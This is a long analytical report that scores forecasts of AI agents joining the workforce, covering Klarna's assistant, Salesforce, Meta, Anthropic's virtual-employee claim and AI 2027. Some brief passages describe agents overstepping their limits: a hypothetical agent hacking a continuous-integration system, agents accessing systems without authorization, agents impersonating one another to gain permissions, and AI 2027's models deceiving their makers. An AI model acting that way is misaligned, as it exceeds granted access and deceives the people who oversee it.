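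Review can't explain why downloads failed to rise. More releases don't create more customers, and a user who already has a good calendar app won't install a second one just because it was cheap to write. Some of the new software may also be for a company's own use, as McKinsey's survey suggests, and would never appear in an app store, so download counts wouldn't reflect its value.

In the same studies, agents wrote most of the code in the company's pull requests by April 2026, but each developer still chose what to work on and was responsible for the result. The agents resembled powerful tools more than new members of the workforce.

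### Jobs at the bottom of the ladder

The economist Luis Garicano recalls Altman saying in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In May 2026 Altman told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had. TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* quotes him as saying "my intuitions were just off".

Altman attributed his change of mind to an experiment in which he let AI answer some of his emails and Slack messages, labelled as coming from "Sam's AI". He soon stopped because he didn't want to hand over his dealings with people. This is a good reason to think a chief executive is hard to replace, but a weaker one for a junior analyst who spends the day cleaning spreadsheets. His admission concerned employment, and he maintained that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology.

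The national figures support him so far. Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, puts US unemployment at 4.1%, half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had done so, although 39% expect cuts in the coming year.

A national average could easily hide lower employment among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their study's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is compatible with this finding because these young workers are a small part of the labour force. The finding is also compatible with Altman's view that the damage is less than he expected.

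But the gap does not show that agents have joined the workforce. A manager may hire no graduates because her senior staff get more done with a chatbot, or because she expects AI to do junior work in two years.

### Freelancers

Freelance work responds faster than ordinary employment because clients can try an agent on their next project without dismissing anyone. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) describes a market losing its cheapest jobs. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in May 2026.

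Over the year to September 2026, active buyers on Fiverr, a rival marketplace, fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million. Average spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373, but multiplying the two figures suggests that total spending fell by about 18%. Upwork's total volume fell by only about 4%, to $966 million in the second quarter.

These losses started before agents were very useful. IT Business Net cites a study of nearly two million job postings in which demand for freelance writing fell by about 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. In 2023 a client could get a cheap blog post from a chatbot, with no agent involved. Agents may account for more of the later losses, but the marketplaces' figures don't separate their effect from that of chatbots.

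Upwork reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. On more complex work with AI, freelancers' earnings rose by 45%. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. The study suggests that AI has made workers more interchangeable, because less experienced people can now produce work closer to an expert's. This may help beginners win their first contracts and hurt experts who used to charge more.

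*Work at the Frontier*, a joint study that OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, concludes that demand for freelance work is shifting, that clients now combine skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The two companies presumably paid for the research, and both would benefit if clients and freelancers believed that AI creates work. The result is still plausible because it agrees with Upwork's earlier data. But the average budget would also rise if small jobs disappeared, so a larger one doesn't show that freelancers as a group are better off.

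### Two claims, two dates

Altman's deadline was the end of 2025. The table's right-hand column gives results for the same tests a year later, to show whether he was wrong about the direction or only too early.

| Claim | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce: vendors sell agents as workers | Met | Met |
| Workforce: agents finish work to a paid professional's standard | Partly met, mostly in coding | Partly met, in more trades |
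| Workforce: agents hold jobs with no more supervision than a person needs | Missed | Missed |
| Output: agents materially change what companies produce | Missed | Partly met |

Whether Altman's forecast came true depends on how literally one takes "join the workforce." He said only "the first" agents, and coding agents were doing real work in companies by the end of 2025, so on a generous reading they could be said to have joined in some sense. But joining a workforce usually means taking a job, and nobody has documented an agent that did so in either year. Weil's promise of online errands was partly met, since ChatGPT could fill out forms in 2025 but was too unreliable for most people to keep using it for that.

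Altman's claim about company output is harder to score. At the end of 2025, some software teams were writing more code, and a lenient scorer could give him partial credit for that. Most of the evidence that this changed what companies produced comes from 2026, when a third of McKinsey's respondents reported building software instead of buying it. Outside software, there is still little sign of a material change.

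Both predictions missed, though Altman had hedged them with "may," and he could reasonably say that he was about a year early on companies' output. His workforce prediction is harder to defend, because another year of much better models did not produce an agent that could hold a job.

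## Klarna, Salesforce and Meta: employers who announced AI staff

Altman's forecast was about companies in general, but some chief executives made similar claims about their own staff. These should be easier to check, because an employer can see who does the work. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later lender, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, promoted AI agents as "digital labor". In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, forecast that an AI would work as a mid-level engineer that year.

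### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna built its customer-service assistant with OpenAI. It handles refunds and returns and works in more than 35 languages. On 27 February 2024, a month after the assistant went live, Klarna published its first results, which OpenAI's *Klarna* repeats on a page that promotes ChatGPT to businesses. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

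OpenAI does not explain how Klarna converted chats into a number of jobs. If 700 people had handled the 2.3 million conversations, each would have had about 3,290 in the month, or one every three minutes for a full-time agent working roughly 160 hours. The number of jobs depends on how long a chat would have kept a person busy.

| Assumption about human agents | Jobs needed for 2.3 million chats a month |
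|---|---|
| 11 minutes per chat, one customer at a time | About 2,640 |
| 11 minutes per chat, four customers at once | About 660 |
| 2 minutes per chat, one customer at a time | About 480 |

The 11 minutes is how long the customer took to get an answer, and human agents often chat with several customers at once. On that basis, Klarna's figure of 700 is reasonable. Simply multiplying the number of chats by 11 minutes would have given a much higher figure.

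The conversion still assumes that a person would otherwise have handled every chat. Some customers probably asked a question only because they could get an instant answer at midnight, and would otherwise have looked it up in the app. Others may have needed a person anyway after talking to the assistant. If those two groups made up a fifth of the chats (an invented figure), the assistant would have replaced 560 agents.

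A bigger problem is that the assistant's share of chats doesn't measure its share of the work. If the remaining third of chats had been as easy as the assistant's two-thirds, 350 people could have handled them. But in May 2025, more than a year later, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company still outsourced work to "the few thousand human agents", according to a Bloomberg interview published in The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Even if "a few thousand" meant only 2,000, the 700 agents' worth of work credited to the assistant would be about a quarter of the total. Some of the human agents may have worked part-time or answered phones, but they were probably also handling the longer and harder cases.

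That would also make the satisfaction scores weaker evidence. If the assistant tells customers when their next payment is due while people handle complaints about missing parcels, equal scores don't show that the two are equally good at the job.

### What the assistant saved

Klarna's AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service chats and, on the company's figures, cut the cost of customer service and operations by about 16%. According to The Information, Klarna reported in the filing for its stock-market listing that the assistant did the work of more than 800 full-time staff and saved $39 million in 2024. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter on financial technology, found in the same filing that customer service and operations cost $203 million that year. Without the assistant, they would have cost $242 million. The percentage saved on customer service alone was probably larger,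 because some of these costs have nothing to do with chats.

Fintech Takes also noticed that the department's costs had fallen faster before the assistant existed. They fell by $47 million in 2023, from $287 million to $240 million, and by $37 million in 2024. Klarna's figure could still be right, since the assistant could account for all of the 2024 drop. But costs fell by more than that in 2023 without the assistant, so the accounts alone can't show that it caused the 2024 drop.

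Klarna's falling headcount is even weaker evidence, because the company outsources customer service (Fortune, 2024), so the 700 agents were never part of that headcount. Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive (2025). Its filing attributed the decline partly to AI. Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026) reports that headcount at the end of 2025 was 49% below its level three years earlier.

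Siemiatkowski says about 20% of staff leave each year, and from 2023 Klarna stopped most hiring outside engineering. A company that started with 5,527 employees, lost 20% of them every year and replaced nobody would have 4,422 after one year, 3,537 after two and 2,830 after three. Klarna's actual figures are very close to these, so its headcount fell about as fast as people left. AI may be the reason Klarna could manage without them, but we can infer almost nothing from the rate of decline about how much work AI took over.

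Klarna's best evidence is that its revenue rose by 104% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025 while its operating expenses fell by 8%. Few companies double their revenue with half the staff. However, The Star reports that Klarna outsourced more of its operations during those years. Contractors don't count as employees, so outsourcing raises revenue per employee even without any help from AI.

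The figure of 700 in Klarna's announcement seems unrelated to the company's 2022 layoffs, which also affected about 700 people. When Shibu asked about this for Entrepreneur, Klarna's press office said there was no connection. The dates support this, because Klarna cut those jobs well before it launched the assistant.

### Hiring people again

In February 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do", according to Fortune (2025). In May he said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost when organising customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He now wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

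Many readers took this as a retreat from AI, but it was a small one. The new scheme began with two people, who would log in and work remotely "in an Uber type of setup". Siemiatkowski wanted it to replace outsourced workers eventually, so its success would not have reversed the AI assistant's gains. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and was "very much still AI-first". The same month, the company used an AI avatar of Siemiatkowski to present its quarterly results.

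By September he had gone further. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) quotes him as saying that Klarna had "over indexed" on AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting course. Klarna was advertising more than two dozen jobs. One reason was that he expected investors to care about growth and about what Klarna offered its customers. He thought the roughly $2 million saved by replacing Salesforce's software with tools Klarna built using AI, for example, was too small to interest them. His finance chief, Niclas Neglen, maintained that AI would also improve the service.

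Klarna has kept using the assistant. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that it did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). That is at most 7% more agents than the 800 or so in the filing, while Klarna's active customers grew by 28% in the year to December 2025. Unless customers had begun to contact Klarna less often, the assistant's share of the work was flat or falling.

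Klarna did better on cost per customer. Its total spending on customer service and operations had stopped falling, and rose from $46 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $51 million in the last quarter of 2025. But it had so many more customers that the cost for each one fell from about 50 cents to 43.

Siemiatkowski's forecasts for the workforce have become more cautious. In August 2024 he spoke of about 2,000 employees, without a deadline. In May 2025 he expected the number to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, and thought AI would very likely speed up the decline within 12 months. In February 2026, three months before that year was up, he still put the number at about 3,000, and now expected it to fall below 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. If a fifth of the staff left every year and Klarna replaced nobody,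 the number would fall below 2,000 in early 2028. Klarna could therefore replace about half of those who leave and still meet the 2030 forecast. He expects the jobs that last to be those that depend on personal relationships, such as looking after large retailers.

Klarna (2026) reported a net loss of $65 million on revenue of just over $1 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That loss was larger than the total the assistant had reportedly saved by November 2025. The saving was useful, but whether Klarna makes money depends much more on its lending.

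### Salesforce's digital labor

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers. Its product Agentforce lets these companies set up agents for work such as answering enquiries. The term "digital labor" suggests a comparison between agents and hired staff, and Benioff has supported that comparison by saying that agents allowed his own company to employ fewer support staff.

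A smaller support department is better evidence than a product launch, but Klarna's case shows that headcount alone proves little. A company can also shrink a department by outsourcing the work, answering more slowly or leaving vacancies open. The number of customers who pay for agents and the share of cases that agents hand to a person would be more useful for judging digital labor.

Salesforce promotes a different figure, the number of "Agentic Work Units" its platform has delivered. In its results for the quarter to October 2026, Salesforce (2026) reported 15.2 billion to date, 7.2 billion of them in that quarter. The total now includes two acquired agent products, Fin and Qualified, so some of the growth came from buying other companies.

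If each of Salesforce's units were equivalent to one of Klarna's customer-service chats, at 3,290 chats per person per month, 7.2 billion units in a quarter would be the work of about 730,000 full-time agents. Klarna's original estimate of $40 million for 700 agents values each one at about $57,000 a year, so Salesforce's customers would be saving over $10 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Salesforce's entire revenue of $11.6 billion. Salesforce could charge a great deal for savings that large, so a unit must be much smaller than a solved case, and the total can't be converted into jobs.

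Spending is a better guide, because customers can stop paying for agents that don't work. On the company's December earnings call, Benioff said that bookings for AI products had risen 180% in a year, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Use of the credits that pay for certain AI services rose nearly 150% in a single quarter. These are large increases, but they may have started from a low base, since The Information reported in March 2025 that Salesforce had struggled to sell its agents.

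Salesforce's shares fell about 11% after it forecast lower revenue for the next quarter than analysts expected. CNA's *Salesforce shares slide on weaker-than-expected revenue forecast* concluded that the company's AI products had not yet produced the growth investors wanted. Quarterly revenue rose 13%, or about 8% without the $470 million from Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought. Salesforce's managers said contracted revenue would grow more slowly mainly because the previous year's figures would now include Informatica, and Benioff pointed out that revenue was the highest in the company's history.

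A falling share price is a poor test of whether agents can do a job, however, because investors also worry that AI will reduce demand for ordinary business software, and better agents would add to that worry. A company that needs fewer support staff needs fewer software licences for them, and Klarna had already dropped Salesforce and built its own tools.

In November 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Cresta, another AI customer-service platform, according to Mint's *Salesforce stock crashes 11% in pre-market trade despite Q3 earnings beat*. Salesforce may have wanted Cresta's customers, or thought its own agents weren't good enough.

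### Meta's mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg's forecast that AI would work as a mid-level engineer by the end of 2025 was more ambitious than the other two claims. A mid-level engineer can usually turn a rough description of a feature into working software, ask the right colleagues for help and fix what breaks afterwards. Coding agents on sale by then could finish many separate tasks, but nobody has documented one that did this job with no more supervision than an engineer gets.

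Meta nevertheless reorganised because it expected agents to do much more soon. Zuckerberg's executives began planning in January and February 2026, when they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, made by its competitor Anthropic. His senior staff worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. In May the company laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 employees to teams focused on AI.

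On 2 July Mark Zuckerberg told staff that the development of agents had not sped up as he had expected over at least the previous four months, and that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", according to a recording heard by Reuters and reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. He admitted that the reorganisation had been less "clean" than it could have been and that executives had misjudged its timing.

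Zuckerberg was disappointed that progress had not sped up, but he did not say it had stopped. If the reported scores are right, the best result on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November, just after he spoke. He expected Meta to see more significant benefits within three to six months, so that forecast is not due until early January 2027.

The layoffs are weak evidence that agents had replaced anyone. Meta was cutting costs partly to pay for AI infrastructure, on which it was projected to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, and it would have needed that money even if agents had not helped its engineers. But the executives seem to have believed what they said about agents, because they moved thousands of people on that basis and then had to explain the results to staff who were already unhappy.

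In April 2026, four months after the deadline for the AI engineer, Meta was still studying how its employees work. It installed software on US employees' computers that tracked their mouse movements and other activity to train AI. Employees could not opt out. Meta paused the programme in June while it investigated the exposure of sensitive data, and said participation would be voluntary if it resumed.

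### Why customer service was easier to count

Klarna could publish a figure for jobs because customer service is mostly short, similar cases. A customer who asks for a refund, for example, either gets it or doesn't within minutes. Klarna can time the chat, ask the customer to rate it and check whether she contacts the company again. With millions of chats a month, it can compare the assistant with human agents on almost any category of question.

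Even this check is incomplete, because a customer who gives up also doesn't write again and so looks the same in the data as one who got what she wanted. Klarna had good satisfaction scores from the first month, but 15 months later its chief executive was talking about lower quality.

Engineering work has no unit comparable to a customer service chat. Tests can check a single bug fix, but a mid-level engineer also chooses how to build things, and a bad choice may not cause trouble until another team builds on it months later. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, agents wrote most of the code in pull requests, but each developer still decided what to work on. Meta could not work out how many engineers it could do without by counting the pull requests its agents write.

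The table gives a verdict on each of the three claims. Klarna and Benioff were describing products already in use or on sale, so the deadline for their claims is the date they made them. The verdicts take later evidence into account.

| Employer's claim | Product claim | Task claim | Role claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna: an assistant does the work of 700 agents | Met | Partly met, on simpler cases | Missed |
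| Salesforce: agents are digital labor | Met | Partly met, on the company's own figures | Missed |
| Meta: an AI works as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Met | Partly met, on separate coding tasks | Missed |

Klarna claimed that its AI assistant did work "equivalent" to that of 700 agents. This is a claim about volume, and it holds up fairly well. The claim that AI could fill the role counts as a miss, because people still had to take the cases the assistant could not handle, and because Siemiatkowski's statement that AI could do all human jobs was plainly wrong about Klarna's own customer service.

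Each company also stood to benefit from its claim. Klarna was heading for a stock-market listing, and Fintech Takes observes that much of its case to investors rested on costs it said AI had cut. OpenAI used Klarna's results to advertise ChatGPT. Salesforce sells the agents it praises, and Meta had layoffs to explain. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that he published the 700 figure because he was worried about AI's effect on society and wanted to be open about it, and he may well have been sincere. But the announcement also hurt investors in Teleperformance, a French call-centre company whose shares fell steeply afterwards, though Klarna itself still needed a few thousand human agents the following year.

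## Anthropic's forecast of virtual employees within a year

In April 2025, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said the company expected virtual employees to begin appearing on corporate networks within the next year, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*. They would have their own "memories", roles, and company accounts and passwords, and far more autonomy than the agents of the time.

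The date comes from journalists' paraphrases, which differ. Axios' version sets a deadline of April 2026. Nolan (2025), in *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away*, wrote that virtual employees could emerge "as early as next year", which sets no deadline, though a lenient reader could take it to mean any time in 2026. April is the fairer deadline, but a second check in December would help tell whether Clinton was wrong or only early.

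### Why a security officer would say it

Clinton's job includes deciding who and what can log in to Anthropic's systems, so an agent becomes a problem for him as soon as it has an account, whether or not it does good work. An incompetent AI bookkeeper with the bank login may be more dangerous than a competent one. He told Axios that companies still had to work out how to secure an AI employee's accounts, how much network access to give it, and who would be responsible for its actions.

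His example was an agent that, while trying to finish another task, hacks the company's continuous integration system, where new code is merged and tested before release. He said this would be "a punishable offense" for a person, and asked who would be responsible if an agent did it after running for a couple of weeks.

This makes Clinton's forecast a claim about whether companies will give agents accounts, however well or badly the agents do their jobs. Nolan set it beside a memo from Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, who told managers to show why AI couldn't do a job before they hired anyone. Lütke's rule, by contrast, depends on how well AI works.

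Anthropic sells the models that virtual employees would run on, so warning that such employees are a year away also promotes its own products. Clinton still had a good reason to speak early, because large companies take a long time to change who can log in to which systems.

### What an identity for an agent is

An identity is an entry in a company's directory of everyone who may use its systems. It comes with credentials, such as a password or digital key, that prove who is logging in, and permissions that determine what the holder can open or change. Ordinary software can have an identity too. Okta, which sells login systems, released a product for monitoring such "non-human" identities two months before Clinton's interview.

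An agent without its own identity has to use a person's. Suppose an AI bookkeeper changes a supplier's bank details and the next payment goes to a fraudster. If the agent used the human bookkeeper's login, the records show that she made the change. A separate login lets the company trace the change to the agent and shut it out without locking her out. The company can also give the agent fewer permissions than she has, such as letting it prepare payments but not send them.

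Microsoft built its agent Scout along these lines. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* (2026), Scout's credentials cover only the task at hand, it can access only what the company has approved, and sensitive actions can require a person's approval. In Scout's successor, Autopilot, a named person is also responsible for each agent. This partly answers Clinton's question, because the company knows whom to ask, but that person may have been asleep when the agent made its mistake and may not be able to explain it.

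### What existed in April 2026

When the year in Clinton's forecast ended, Anthropic's products had some of the features he described. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that Claude could remember things between conversations for paying subscribers from October 2025 and for everyone from March 2026. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, became generally available on 9 April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), a user gives Cowork a folder on her computer, and it plans the work and edits the files by itself. She can also schedule tasks, such as a report every Friday.

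However, Cowork had no account of its own. It worked on the user's computer, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac* reported that anyone who texted it instructions from a phone had to leave the computer awake with the Claude app running. Scheduled tasks also give an agent only limited freedom, because the user has already decided what it should do and when.

Companies that wanted more could build it themselves with Managed Agents, a service for running agents that Anthropic launched in April. Anthropic (2026) announced built-in memory for these agents on 23 April, almost exactly a year after Clinton's interview. In May, Microsoft was still previewing agents with their own user identities.

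The closest matches to Clinton's description that month were probably two agents already running shops, Andon Labs' Luna and Anthropic's Claudius. But AI companies ran both as experiments on themselves, and neither shows that ordinary firms were ready to do the same.

### The always-on agents of late 2026

An always-on agent runs on a computer in the cloud and looks for work without waiting for a message. In June 2026 Microsoft introduced Scout, the first of its always-on agents, which it named "Autopilots" (Microsoft, 2026). Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which joins a company's Slack as a team member. According to Quartz (2026), the agent remembers what it reads in a channel and can act without being asked. Four larger launches followed in the autumn.

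| Agent | Whose accounts it uses | What it does unprompted | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Autopilot | Its own identity | Watches channels, follows up on conversations | Some US business customers |
| Google's Gemini agent | Its own account and email address | Works towards goals, for days if necessary | Business customers in a closed preview |
| OpenAI Dots | The user's saved passwords | Background research, without changing anything | Subscribers to expensive plans |
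| Claude Duet | The user's connected accounts | Checks accounts every few hours, flags what needs attention | Individual US subscribers on a waitlist |

Microsoft's Autopilot comes closest to what Clinton described. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), the user names the agent, chooses its goals and approves a plan, and the agent then works around the clock on projects that may last weeks. The user can also give it a role, according to Dawn.fi's *Microsoft esitteli uudenlaisen tekoälyagentin* (2026). In Microsoft's example, Autopilot collects receipts from an inbox, fills in an expense claim on a website and checks with the user before submitting it. Agents often failed at this sort of task on OSWorld 2.0, so the final check is sensible, but it helps only if the user looks at the total.

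Google announced its agent on 8 October. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) quotes the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, as writing that it could work "on behalf of a specific role in an organization", such as an analyst in the finance department. IT Masters Mag's *Google Cloud presenta el nuevo agente Gemini para empresas* (2026) reports that the agent has information about the company's team structure and approval procedures, though it may not always apply them, like Luna with its attendance policy.

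Dots and Duet are closer to personal assistants. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that Dots signs in to websites with the user's saved passwords without showing them to the model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* describes an example from OpenAI in which the agent noticed that a tester had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and submitted it after the tester approved it. Because OpenAI chose the example, it is weak evidence of how often the agent notices such things.

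Duet asks for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything, according to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?*. Anthropic admits that Duet can misjudge urgency. Anthropic also left Duet out of its Team and Enterprise plans at first, so companies on those plans could not use it as a virtual employee.

Adoption figures are scarce, and those that companies publish cover broader platforms or other products. Microsoft lets administrators see how many of their staff use Autopilot, but its announcement gives no total. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise, the platform on which the new agent runs, but the platform had customers before the agent existed. On the day it launched Dots, OpenAI reported more than 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, according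 to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Almost none of them can have been using Dots. Late in the year, Kiplinger still described adoption of agents as in its "early days".

### The four parts of the forecast

| Part | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Mostly present | Present |
| A defined role | Present in experiments and in customer service | Present, as a setting the user chooses |
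| Its own accounts | Mostly absent outside experiments and previews | Present in Autopilot and Google's agent, for few customers |
| Freedom to act unprompted | Mostly scheduled tasks | Present, with approval for sensitive actions |

Accounts were the last part to arrive, and they were the part that worried Clinton. Memory and roles need only better software, but an account also needs someone at the customer's company to agree to it.

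The role is the weakest of the four, because a user can create one by typing "procurement assistant" into a box.

### Why companies hesitate

New employees get logins too, but agents' logins are more worrying, partly because there can be many more of them. A company hires people one at a time, but a single user can start several agents in an afternoon, and Google's agent can create temporary sub-agents, each with its own identity. The research firm Forrester, quoted by Kiplinger, warns that "nonhuman identity is still a mess", that agents can impersonate one another and gain permissions they shouldn't have, and that their numbers grow faster than anyone can track.

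Another reason is that agents read confidential material. Autopilot starts by going through the past 30 days of emails, meetings, chats and files that its user can open, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026). Colleagues can then ask it questions in a group chat. A manager's agent might have read about next month's redundancies, and it must not reveal them to a colleague who asks about the budget. Microsoft applies its existing document access controls, but these protect a company only if it has labelled its documents properly, which many probably haven't. The Next Web predicted in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* that employees as well as compliance staff would object to an AI that follows workplace conversations.

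Some employees install agents without permission. Microsoft's Agent 365, a system for managing agents, went on general sale in May 2026, and Microsoft (2026) described tools that let a company find and block OpenClaw agents on employees' computers. OpenClaw is open-source software for running agents, and Scout also runs on it. A company may therefore block an agent that an employee has installed and approve a similar one that it can monitor.

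During 2026, agents from several leading laboratories accessed computer systems without authorization. This gave cautious firms a good reason to wait, though nobody seems to have measured how it affected firms' willingness to grant agents access.

Agent makers have responded with more controls. Pichai said releasing the Gemini agent to businesses first would help Google solve the hardest security and scale problems. In November, Anthropic began letting companies run Managed Agents on their own systems and keep the agents' credentials themselves (Anthropic 2026). Claude's memory is off by default for business customers but on for individuals.

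These controls reduce the risk, but they also make the agent less like an employee. A manager who has to approve every message the agent sends is still doing part of its job. She would do the same for a new hire in the first week, then check less and less. Autopilot's administrators can allow some actions without approval, so a company could reduce its checks in the same way, but the first customers had used Autopilot for only a few weeks by December. Microsoft also lets companies cap what each user's agent may spend. An agent that reaches the cap stops working and stops watching for new messages, so somebody has to be ready to take over.

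Employees' feelings matter too. In 2024 Lattice, which sells software for managing staff performance, said that AI bots should be part of the workforce and appear on the organisation chart. It reversed course after complaints.

### Amodei's forecast about jobs

In May 2025, a month after Clinton's interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast is not yet due. It had not come true after one year, when US unemployment was still close to 4%. The fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI is in the direction Amodei feared, but it is far smaller than half.

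Amodei's forecast and Clinton's are largely independent. Chatbots alone could eliminate enough junior jobs to make Amodei's forecast correct, even if no agent ever had a company account. Companies could also give accounts to thousands of agents that arrange meetings and chase late replies without cutting any junior staff.

Anthropic itself was hiring people at the time. Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team* reported that the company planned to triple its communications team of about 20 by the end of 2025. Sasha de Marigny, its head of communications, said she needed experts who could spot an oversimplified explanation or supply context the model lacked. "Critical thinking is still a huge comparative advantage for humans," she said. Applicants had to confirm they hadn't used AI to apply, because she wanted to see their own ability before AI added to it.

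This contradicts neither forecast, though critics could call it hypocrisy. Clinton never said that virtual employees would write good press releases, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic needs more staff even if each person gets more done. De Marigny was also looking for strategists and specialists, whereas Amodei was talking about people in their first jobs. De Marigny's explanation does count against the stronger claim that an agent could take over an entire communications job. She said that if she wanted Claude to do the whole job, she would probably use Claude instead of hiring.

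### How the forecasts score

| Claim | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product: companies can get agents with memory, a role, their own accounts and freedom to act | Partly met | Met |
| Role: such agents hold jobs with no more supervision than a person needs | Missed | Missed |
| Amodei: AI eliminates half of entry-level white-collar jobs by May 2030 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

The product claim was only partly true by the April deadline because agents with their own accounts were still rare. Autopilot fulfilled it in the autumn, about half a year late. Counting Autopilot is lenient, since only some American customers could use it, but the product claim required only that vendors offer such agents. Clinton was nearly right about what vendors would build. If he meant that virtual employees would be common on corporate networks, no published figures show whether he was right.

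Reading Clinton's forecast as a claim that agents would fill a job role is a stretch, though the term "virtual employees" suggests it and the Axios headline used the phrase "fully AI employees". No company has documented an always-on agent that keeps a job without unusual supervision. Companies that sell agents also treat reliability as unsolved. When OpenAI (2026) launched Presence, a product for deploying agents in companies, it wrote that the challenge was now "making them reliable enough to do high-value work in production".

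Clinton's warning has proved more accurate than his predicted date. By the end of 2026, companies that wanted an agent with its own account had to answer the questions he had raised about access and responsibility, and tools to help them had only recently gone on sale.

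## AI 2027 and its cheap remote worker

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which a cheap AI remote worker goes on sale in July 2027. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the policy advocate Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, who was then a student at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows an invented laboratory, OpenBrain, whose models speed up AI research until, in December 2027, one of them is much better than the best person at every mental task. Much of it is about spies, an arms race with China and models that deceive their makers, but it also contains four dated predictions about agents at work.

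### The four predictions

AI 2027 predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be able to order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet but would struggle to attract many users. They would be "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". More specialised coding agents would meanwhile begin to change programming, and would "function more like employees" by taking instructions on Slack or Teams.

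In the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", OpenBrain's model solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly but does badly on long tasks, even simple ones such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". With its help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster, making as much progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI.

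In AI 2027's scenario for late 2026, "AI has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones". The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs make a lot of money.

In the AI 2027 chapter "The Cheap Remote Worker", set in July 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has built AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. The model costs a tenth as much as the company's best model and is "still better than the typical OpenBrain employee". It is "hugely useful for both remote work jobs and leisure", and companies almost stop hiring programmers. This is a strong claim about AI filling a worker's role, but AI 2027 includes only a few sentences on what the model does in an ordinary office.

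*AI 2027* hedged these dates, calling its story "one of many possible futures" and its forecast to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. It said progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. A note added in November 2025 said that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still put most of the probability on later years. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best coders was 2030, and Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

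In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended the precise dates. A vague story is more likely to be true, but he thought a detailed one was useful even if it was unlikely to happen exactly as written. That defense is reasonable, and it means that missing July 2027 by a year would count less against *AI 2027* than a similar miss would against Aschenbrenner, whose tone was more confident.

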